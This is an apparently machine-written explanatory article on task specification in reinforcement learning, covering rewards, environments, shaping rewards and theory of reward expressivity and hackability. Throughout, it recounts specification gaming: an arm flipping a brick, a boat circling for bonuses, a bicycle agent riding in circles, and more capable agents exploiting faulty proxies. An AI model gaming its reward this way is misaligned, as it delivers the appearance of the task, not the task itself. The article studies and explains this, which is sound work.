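# Task specification in reinforcement learning: how rewards, training environments and auxiliary rewards decide whether an agent does what its designer meant

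## What does it mean to specify a task for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. The program acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go and StarCraft II, to control robots and, more recently, to train large language models. Before learning can start, somebody must turn a wish such as "stack these bricks" into a score that a computer can calculate and a setting in which the program can practise. Task specification is a common name for both this work and its product. A program that learns well will score well, but whether it does what its designers wanted depends on how closely the score and the setting match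 the wish.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state*. For a robot arm, the state is the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of the objects around it. The agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Training changes the agent's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

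What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, and most designers make later rewards count for less. They do this with a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of 1 for getting out and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 1, its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand. With γ = 0.99, its return is about 0.91 if it escapes on the tenth step and about 0.37 if it escapes on the hundredth, so a faster escape is better. A policy with the highest expected return is an *optimal policy*, so the discount factor affects which policies are optimal.

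Together, these parts form a *Markov decision process* (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given an action, a reward function and, in most versions, a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Real agents often cannot observe the full state. A card player, for example, cannot see the other hands, and an agent in that position must choose its actions using partial observations and whatever it remembers.

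This list does not include what the designer wants. A learning algorithm works only with the parts of the process, so it cannot detect when the behaviour they jointly favour differs from what the designer intended.

### How much belongs to the specification

Authors differ on what specifying a task includes. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "reward specification" to mean only giving an agent a reward function. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, split the Markov decision process in two. The environment consists of the states, actions and transition probabilities, and the "task specification" consists of the reward function, the starting states, the discount factor and the point at which an episode (one run of the task) ends. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*,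 similarly separates the objective from the dynamics, so that one simulated office can be used for both an agent that should find the kitchen and another that should find the conference room.

The widest sense comes from *Specification gaming*, a post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind. They count the design of the reward, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as parts of the task specification. An *auxiliary reward* is one that designers add to the main reward to help the agent learn or to restrain it. This wide sense is the most useful one for asking whether an agent does what its designer meant. In a simulator, people write the rules of the environment and can make mistakes in them, although Luo and colleagues' description of the environment as the immutable laws of the agent's world is reasonable from the agent's point of view.

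Specifying a task also includes several less visible decisions about what the agent can observe, which actions it can take, where it starts, when an episode ends and how steeply future rewards are discounted. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on these choices and finds general agreement that they affect how well agents train, but calls the subject underexplored.

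Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, measured how much these choices matter. They took simulated robot tasks whose designers had already tuned the set-up, returned one choice at a time to its raw form, retrained the agent, and scored every result in the same untuned environment. For a humanoid figure, the fully tuned set-up scored 7,554. The score fell to 5,237 with a sparse reward, which gives the agent much less frequent feedback, and to 5,735 when every episode started from the same state. Three other changes lowered the score far more than changing the reward did. It fell to 705 without early termination, the rule that ends an episode when the agent has failed, to 67 with raw motor torques as the actions, and to 0 with raw observations.

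That order does not hold for other robots. For a simulated hand, the sparse reward alone lowered the score from 38,777 to 0, while practice with a single goal, supposedly the cruder option, more than tripled the original score. These scores also measure whether the agent learned the task at all. An agent that scores 0 has usually learned nothing useful, which is a different problem from learning the wrong thing.

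White's paper gives an example of the latter, in which a taxi on a small grid must fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. The taxi loses one point on nearly every step and a little more for turning, and this extra penalty doubles once the passenger is on board. White lets the discount factor vary from one move to the next, so a designer can mark the pickup as the end of a subtask by giving it a very low discount factor. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi takes the best route, for a total of −7.7. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, penalties after that moment are left out of the calculation. The taxi then makes fewer turns on the way to the passenger and more afterwards, when the penalty for turning is higher, for a total of −8.

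In a third version, White attached the zero to a state instead of to the act of picking up, so it applied whenever the taxi was on the pickup square with the passenger inside. Every visit to that square then cancelled all later costs. The taxi collected the passenger, then drove one square away and back indefinitely, because returning cost 2.6 points and the trip to the destination cost more. The rewards and the grid were the same in all three versions, so inspecting the reward function alone would not have revealed the problem.

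### The Lego brick

Krakovna and colleagues define *specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call this "reward hacking". Their everyday example is a student who copies homework answers when the teacher rewards correct answers but wants the student to learn. By 2020 they had collected around 60 cases from artificial agents. Their opening example, now a standard illustration, is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one but turned the red one over instead.

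The case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The simulated arm had six joints and three fingers, and each action set the speed of all nine. The agent observed the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the point where the fingertips would meet. When the researchers left out these distances, the agent needed two to three times as much practice. An episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. The main reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise.

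The agent never learned to stack when it had only that reward and both bricks started on the table. Random arm movements almost never put one brick on top of another, so the agent had no success to learn from. Popov and colleagues therefore added auxiliary rewards for intermediate progress, called *shaping rewards*, and tried several combinations of them.

| Component | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
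| Reach | Meeting point of the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Distance to first brick | Rises as the gripper approaches | 0 to 0.125 |
| Distance to stacking site | Rises as the grasped brick approaches the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |

Only the "Stack" row states what the researchers wanted. The problem arose from the "Grasp" row, which tests only whether the brick is above a certain height. Popov and colleagues note beside it that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But the code has to measure the height from a particular spot on the brick, and in one version of the reward that spot was on the bottom face. The agent turned the brick upside down, which raised the bottom face past the threshold, and collected the reward without grasping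 the brick. Popov and colleagues attribute the failure to the wrong reference point on the brick.

The reward for grasping was a fixed amount, given once the bottom face of the red brick was above 3 cm. The DeepMind post describes it as a reward for the height of that face, which suggests that it grew as the face rose. The agent could then have earned more by lifting the brick, or by putting it upside down on top of the blue one, and a reader asked about this. Krakovna replied that the reward was fixed, which agrees with the original paper, and that the post's wording needed correcting. The fixed reward explains the flip, because turning the brick over was the easy way to reach the threshold and the grasp component offered nothing extra for going higher.

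The flip, the field's standard example of a bad reward, was a failure of a shaping reward. The reward for the final outcome already required stacked bricks, and Popov and colleagues report no fault in it. The post, however, treats the flip as a case of the final outcome being hard to specify, and suggests a fuller description in which the top face must be above the bottom face and the red brick must line up with the blue one. As a failure of an auxiliary reward, the flip belongs with the post's other well-known case, a boat in the game CoastRunners that circled to collect bonus targets instead of finishing the race.

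The boat is the worse case, since Krakovna and colleagues say that its shaping reward made circling the optimal policy. Flipping the brick was probably never optimal, even under the faulty reward. Popov and colleagues say that policies with an average return above 100 stack the bricks reliably, and a 150-step episode can only reach 100 if the reward arrives at every step for which its condition holds. On that basis, a brick that lay upside down for the whole episode would bring in at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 from the grasp component, or 75 if the program also treated it as grasped when it calculated the distance to the stacking site. If the faulty version used the same amounts, stacking would have brought in more, and the agent probably got stuck on flipping because it was a mediocre solution that was easy to reach.

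Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while designing these rewards. Some agents learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The researchers eventually trained policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

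The researchers also succeeded without a shaping reward. They went back to the plain reward, 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, but started each practice episode somewhere along the path of an arm that could already do the task, and shortened the episodes to 50 steps. Every agent learned to stack within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The agent had learned nothing from the same reward with different starting positions, which is a strong reason to count the training environment as part of the specification. The result also suggests that designers have some choice between helping through the reward and helping through the starting positions, and that the latter would not have given this agent a grasping reward to collect by accident.

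### A valid solution or a failure

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to judge cases like this. Someone who develops learning algorithms wants to know whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective. Atari games are used to test this, and it does not matter for the test whether the agent wins through a loophole. An agent that finds one has achieved the objective, perhaps in a way nobody had thought of, and they call this a good sign. Someone who wants bricks stacked sees the same behaviour as a failure.

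The first view comes naturally to many researchers because of how they work. Roy points out that most of them report results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions, so they never have to write one. Park and colleagues add that the usual robotics benchmarks already include a good deal of task-specific tuning, which hides how much human work it took to make the task learnable.

The post also argues that misspecification causes these behaviours, not any flaw in the learning algorithm. It warns that accurate specification becomes more important as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and settle for something close to the intended behaviour, while a strong one finds the loophole. This is convincing for the boat, where the loophole gave the most reward, but less so for the brick. By the arithmetic above, a stronger algorithm would probably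 have moved on from flipping to stacking, so the failure was partly due to the agent not searching far enough. Whether better algorithms make a loophole more or less dangerous seems to depend on whether it gives more reward than the intended solution, which a designer will often not know in advance.

The post places surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at one end and Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and helped it win, at the other. A solution's place on the spectrum depends on how correct the specification was, and according to the post, there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones. Flipping the brick is clearly undesirable, but that judgment relies on a plain English statement, outside the reward function, that one brick should end up on top of the other. The reward record could not have supplied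 this goal, since it shows the same grasp reward of 0.25 whether the arm is holding the brick or has tipped it over.

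## Can a reward function state what the designer wants?

In the Lego case, the goal was clear in English, and the problem arose when the designers turned it into a numerical reward. This step can fail because no reward function expresses the goal, or because one exists but the designer doesn't find it. Theorists have mostly studied whether a suitable reward function exists, while a smaller group of researchers has studied the reward functions people actually write.

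### Which tasks a reward can express

Many researchers assume that a suitable reward always exists. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires defining a task without mentioning rewards.

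Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proposed three ways to define a task in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can influence a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. Alice might define her task as a *set of acceptable policies*. A reward expresses that task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest return from the starting state and every other policy gets less. She might instead define it as an *ordering of policies*, with some excellent, some passable and some to avoid. The returns must then put the policies in the same order. Or she might define it as an *ordering of trajectories*, where a trajectory is one particular run of states and actions. This can cover how the agent succeeds as well as whether it does. For example, Alice could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least to get halfway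 within twenty.

Abel and colleagues considered only *Markov* rewards, which depend on the latest step alone. For each of the three definitions, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no such reward.

Their most interesting example needs only two states and two actions. Picture a robot that walks back and forth between a front room and a back room and lights either a red or a green lamp on each visit. The designer wants a different colour in each room and does not care which room gets which. Two policies are acceptable, (red, green) and (green, red), and two are not, (red, red) and (green, green). Let F(red) be the total discounted reward from lighting the red lamp on every visit to the front room, B(red) the same for the back room, and so on. Since the lamps do not affect where the robot goes, the return J of a policy is just an F term plus a B term, and it follows that

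J(red, green) + J(green, red) = J(red, red) + J(green, green)

because each side equals F(red) + F(green) + B(red) + B(green). If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest possible return, the two unacceptable ones must have the same return, since neither can be higher and the totals match. So any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes all four optimal. Abel and colleagues give a more natural task of the same type, in which an agent on a grid must keep moving in one direction, whichever direction that is.

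The lamp task needs memory because the right colour in the back room depends on the colour in the front room, and a Markov reward scores each step without that information. If the state included the last colour used, a reward of 1 for every change of colour would be enough. Whether a Markov reward can express this task therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state, which is separate from the reward function.

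It is unclear how often designers run into this limit. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the environments, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But people do not choose their tasks at random, and the acceptable ways of doing an ordinary task are probably more alike than randomly chosen policies.

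Abel and colleagues also wrote algorithms that, given a task and an environment, either construct a suitable reward or correctly determine that none exists. The algorithms are efficient, but Alice must supply a complete model of the environment and, for a task of the first type, a list of acceptable policies. A designer who could list the acceptable policies for a real problem would have little need to use reinforcement learning to find one.

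Another of their theorems, which matters more in practice, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice therefore has to know which environments Bob will operate in before she can be sure that her reward is right.

### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a designer's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to capture them. They start from preferences between outcomes instead of policies. An outcome is a history of observations and actions, or a lottery that yields different histories with different probabilities. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

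- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
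- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ, which can depend on that step but not on what follows it.

The four conditions other than temporal γ-indifference come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's decision theory. Together they guarantee a utility, a number that measures the value of a whole history. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility, but calculating that amount may require the entire history so far. Temporal γ-indifference removes this need. The factor γ is the discount factor and may vary from step to step, as in White's taxi example.

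The lamp task violates the condition about time, because the lamp in the front room determines which colour is better in the back room, and no fixed factor can turn one preference into its opposite. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later handled such cases by adding to the state. Preferences about risk can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between 0 and 1, and the designer cares mainly about a steady total. The agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it has to remember the first result. Adding that result to the state is enough to fix this problem too.

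Hard limits are more awkward because they can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example. For a concrete one, suppose a taxi firm wants its cars to earn as much as possible while averaging no more than one scrape per hundred trips. The fast route earns 10 points a trip and leads to two scrapes per hundred trips, the slow route earns 4 and leads to one, and a parked car earns nothing and has no scrapes. The firm must prefer the slow route to the fast one. Now suppose that each car stays parked half the time. The fast route then averages 5 points and one scrape, which is within the limit, and the slow route averages 2 points and half a scrape, so the firm prefers the fast route. A penalty for scrapes cannot reproduce both preferences, because the penalty for each scrape per hundred trips would have to be more than 6 points a trip for the firm to prefer the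 slow route when the cars always drive, but less than 6 for it to prefer the fast route when they drive half the time.

Some critics doubt that designers' preferences are complete. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale. One response is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. For the lamp task, one reward could count red lamps and another green lamps, with a minimum for each. Bowling and colleagues point out that such combinations express goals a single reward cannot by breaking at least one of the five conditions.

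For many engineering tasks, these limits are probably not the main obstacle. A plain reward for stacked bricks expressed that goal well enough, though the agent needed help to learn from it. Making one good policy optimal is easier than ranking every policy correctly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier proof that for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. But in a tiny environment with four deterministic policies, they found that reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings. The ranking of inferior policies matters because an agent passes through many of them during training and may never reach the best one.

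### When a better score can mean worse behaviour

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to train an agent on a *proxy reward*, the one that designers actually use, in place of the *true reward*, a hypothetical one that scores behaviour exactly as the designer would. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. In symbols, there are two policies π and π′ with

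J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. The definition is relative to an environment and to a set of policies, and the choice of that set turns out to matter a great deal.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. The proxy reward gives 1 point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms.

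| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy return from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Switching from the bedroom and kitchen to all three rooms would raise the proxy return by the same amount and raise the true return too. The definition therefore establishes only that some change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, without predicting that training will find it.

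A proxy that gives a point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Any increase in the proxy return then means that at least one more of those two rooms is cleaned, and neglecting the kitchen can cancel the owner's gain from at most one room. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is also unhackable, even though it ignores the differences in value. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives a higher return for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more than the other two combined.

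This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1. The argument for safety relied on the proxy return changing in whole steps, but with probabilities it can rise by an arbitrarily small amount while the true return falls by a lot.

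The main theorem generalises this to every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted and the rewards as weights. Each policy is a point in a space of these visit counts, and each reward function sets the direction in which the return rises fastest. If the proxy's direction differs even slightly from the true reward's, some small step raises the return under the proxy and lowers it under the true reward. Stochastic policies fill a region of this space with no gaps, so there is always a policy at the end of that step.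 Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not rule out such steps, because both sets still have volume.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many policies and at least two of them differ in their visit counts, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. In the proof, they gradually turn the direction of the true reward until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. Just before the swap the two policies tie, so the new reward no longer distinguishes between them but hasn't reversed the order of any policies. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form a finite set, which is why the robot that definitely cleans or definitely leaves each room could have a safe proxy.

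Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that no agent would ever learn. They still conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or how hard they optimise, and that nobody can safely optimise a learned reward without checking the resulting policy before using it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the optimal policy under the current proxy and a reference policy, and proves that its proxy is unhackable relative to them. This guarantee is weaker, but it concerns a policy that the designer might actually use.

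### What people write

Even designers who know their field well often seem to fail to find a good reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. It examined the rewards in ten of them using eight checks, after contacting many of the researchers for missing details. Four checks identify definite faults: unsafe hints about how to drive, a ranking of drives that differs from people's, tolerance of too much risk, and a loophole that the reward encourages and trained agents exploit. The other four identify warning signs, such as a missing consideration or the same outcome counted twice.

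Most of the rewards failed the first three checks, and in some tests all of them did. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards encouraged behaviour that is only correlated with good driving, and two more arguably did. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Another rewarded steering straight at all times.

The check on risk is to find the point at which two options have equal expected returns. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for arriving, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying at home. Driving and staying at home have the same expected return when the probability p of a crash satisfies 10(1 − p) − 100p = 0, which makes p one in eleven. So even though the penalty is ten times the reward for arriving, a car that crashed on one trip in twelve would have a higher expected return than one that always stayed at home.

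The review covers research papers, not the software in commercial cars, and it is now five years old. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the same field and argues that researchers still put too little emphasis on reward design.

Every team that described its design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the reward. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

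Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in a small game. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers prepared 5,196 such rewards, trained agents with them, and then changed a setting such as the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the agent. Some rewards that worked well under one setting worked badly under another. Rankings of the rewards by how well the trained agents did were largely uncorrelated across settings. A designer who adjusts a reward until one agent behaves well may therefore be fitting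 it to that agent's settings, which the researchers call *overfitting*.

Then they asked 30 experts to write a reward for the same game and to choose the algorithm and its settings. Of the 30, 68% overfitted their reward to those choices, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended. The percentages are rough because the sample was small. Still, these were specialists working on a simple grid, and they had access to the true measure of success throughout.

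Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a misunderstanding of what a reward does. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, whereas a learning algorithm adds the rewards up. For example, an expert might give 1 for any step on which the agent is fed, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. That order seems sensible, but if the food is in the corner diagonally opposite the water, the agent can collect close to 0.5 per step by staying at the water and drinking. A trip to the food risks thirst on the way and ends in a long, thirsty walk back at −1 per step. By rough arithmetic, these trips average less per step than drinking does, so the optimal policy is never to eat.

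A designer can also go wrong by misjudging the agent. In *Expectation Alignment* (2024), a user chooses a reward based on beliefs about what the agent can do, and those beliefs may be false. Somebody who thinks a cleaning robot cannot climb stairs will not think of penalising it for falling down them. In some cases, the user cannot find a suitable reward because none meets their expectations both in the world as they imagine it and in the agent's model of it.

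Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether a reward matches what the people affected by it want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure that compares a person's preferences between sets of possible trajectories with those the reward implies. It does not require training an agent first, so in principle it avoids fitting the reward to one algorithm. According to the paper, though, the measure could mislead designers if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they really believe.

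### What more capable agents do with a faulty reward

According to the DeepMind post, a weak algorithm can miss a loophole that a stronger one finds. A reward that works after trial and error with one agent may therefore still fail with a better one.

Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on the proxies, and scored the results with the true reward. They sorted the faults into three types. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions. For example, a traffic controller that should reduce both travel time and hard acceleration might get too small a penalty for acceleration. In an *ontology* fault, the proxy measures the same idea in a different way, as when average speed stands in for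 travel time. In a *scope* fault, the proxy covers too little, such as one stretch of road when the designer cares about the whole network.

More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy return but a lower true return than less capable ones. In some cases, behaviour shifted abruptly as model size increased, and the true return dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Because of these shifts, a designer cannot safely assume that a reward that works on a small model will also work on a larger one.

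Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the nine cases. Under their theorem, almost any faulty proxy is hackable, so the other four cases show that hackable proxies do not always lead to harm. They also mention the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its running had looked ordinary for years, with no sign of a problem, until better optimisation produced a cartwheel that scored so far above all earlier results that it broke the simulator.

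The agents of 2022 were small, and these experiments cannot show how often today's systems exploit a faulty reward. The mechanism has reappeared in newer theory, however. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward learned from human judgements as a mixture,

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is an irrelevant feature that happened to earn approval in the data, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the reward that is correct. Optimisation favours outputs with a high total, and some of them have a high s and a poor q. The paper includes a simple example in which training on such a reward lowers the proportion of acceptable outputs, although the reward had looked like a good predictor beforehand.

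All nine faults that Pan and colleagues studied were in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases of unintended solutions, also includes agents that had a reasonable reward but exploited a bug or a missing rule in the environment. According to the paper, the boundary between reward faults and environment faults is fuzzy because rewards and environmental constraints specify a task together.

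## When do rewards for intermediate steps change the task?

Designers add shaping rewards because an agent may never earn the main reward by chance, as happened with the arm that had to stack bricks. Suppose the only reward in a maze is at the exit, and reaching it takes twenty correct turns in a row, with four directions to choose from each time. An agent that moves at random succeeds once in 4²⁰ attempts, or about once in a trillion. Large language models have a milder form of the problem. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that these models usually receive a reward only at the end of a response, which can weaken the learning signal.

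An agent can sometimes learn a task from sparse feedback. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle when its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It needed about 500 falls, on average, before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv attributes the slow learning partly to the sparse feedback, but also sees an advantage in this kind of feedback, because the designer only has to say which situations are good or bad, without knowing the right action in any of them.

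An agent learning to ride a bicycle falls often, so a penalty for falling gives it frequent feedback. But it will almost never reach a distant goal by accident. When Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, moved on to the task of riding to a goal, they added a shaping reward for riding towards it. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account. They rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it", and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent earned a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

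### A bonus that stops the agent finishing

A corridor of four squares, A, B, C and Goal, is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent starts at A and moves one square left or right at a time. Reaching Goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Without shaping, walking straight to Goal has a return of 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, and wandering forever has a return of 0.

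Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for entering B, as encouragement, and the agent receives it every time it enters. If it walks straight to Goal, its return is

1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05

If it shuttles between A and B instead, it collects the bonus on every second step:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The optimal policy is therefore never to finish. Even at C, one step from the end, the agent would get 5 by finishing and 5.26 by turning back.

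Whether the bonus is harmless depends on its size and the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, any bonus below 0.95 would have been harmless, because finishing would still have returned more than shuttling. At γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.1, because an agent that discounts the future less gets more from collecting small bonuses forever. A bonus of 0.5 therefore works at γ = 0.9 but fails at γ = 0.99, the kind of sensitivity that Booth and colleagues measured.

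### Rewarding progress and charging for its loss

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing the optimal policies. Their answer starts by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. The designer can choose any numbers, though usually they are a guess at how promising each state is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives, on top of the main reward,

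F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

So the agent gains reward for moving to a more promising state and loses reward for moving back. The bicycle's reward had no penalty for moving back.

To see why this is safe, take a run that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

- Step 1 contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 2 contributes γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
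- Step 3 contributes γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The +γΦ(s₁) in step 1 cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in step 2, the +γ²Φ(s₂) in step 2 cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in step 3, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping sum*. Only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent does not choose its starting state, so it cannot influence Φ(s₀). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the other term shrinks to 0 in a task that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to remove the term by setting the potential of every terminal state to 0. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the optimal policies stay optimal.

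Suppose the designer drops the bonus in the corridor and gives A, B, C and Goal the potentials 0, 1, 1 and 0. Moving from A to B earns 0.9, and moving back earns −1, which is worth −0.9 after one step of discounting, so a round trip adds nothing. An agent that goes straight to Goal receives 0.9 for the first step, −0.1 for the second and 5 − 1 = 4 for the third, so its discounted return is 0.9 − 0.09 + 3.24 = 4.05.

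| Reward | Shuttling between A and B | Walking to Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0 | 4.05 |
| Goal plus a bonus of 1 for entering B | 5.26 | 5.05 |
| Goal plus potentials 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 4.05 |

Single steps of a loop can earn plenty of shaping reward, as the step into B does, but the agent cannot raise its total return by repeating the loop. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward.

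The result covers bad policies as well as optimal ones, because every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, so the shaped reward is unhackable with respect to the original by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

The condition on terminal states is easy to overlook. Suppose A also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with no reward, and the designer gives it a potential of 5, perhaps because it is next to Goal on the map. Jumping through it earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, more than the 4.05 for walking to Goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition: each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but the potential added by the last step is never subtracted.

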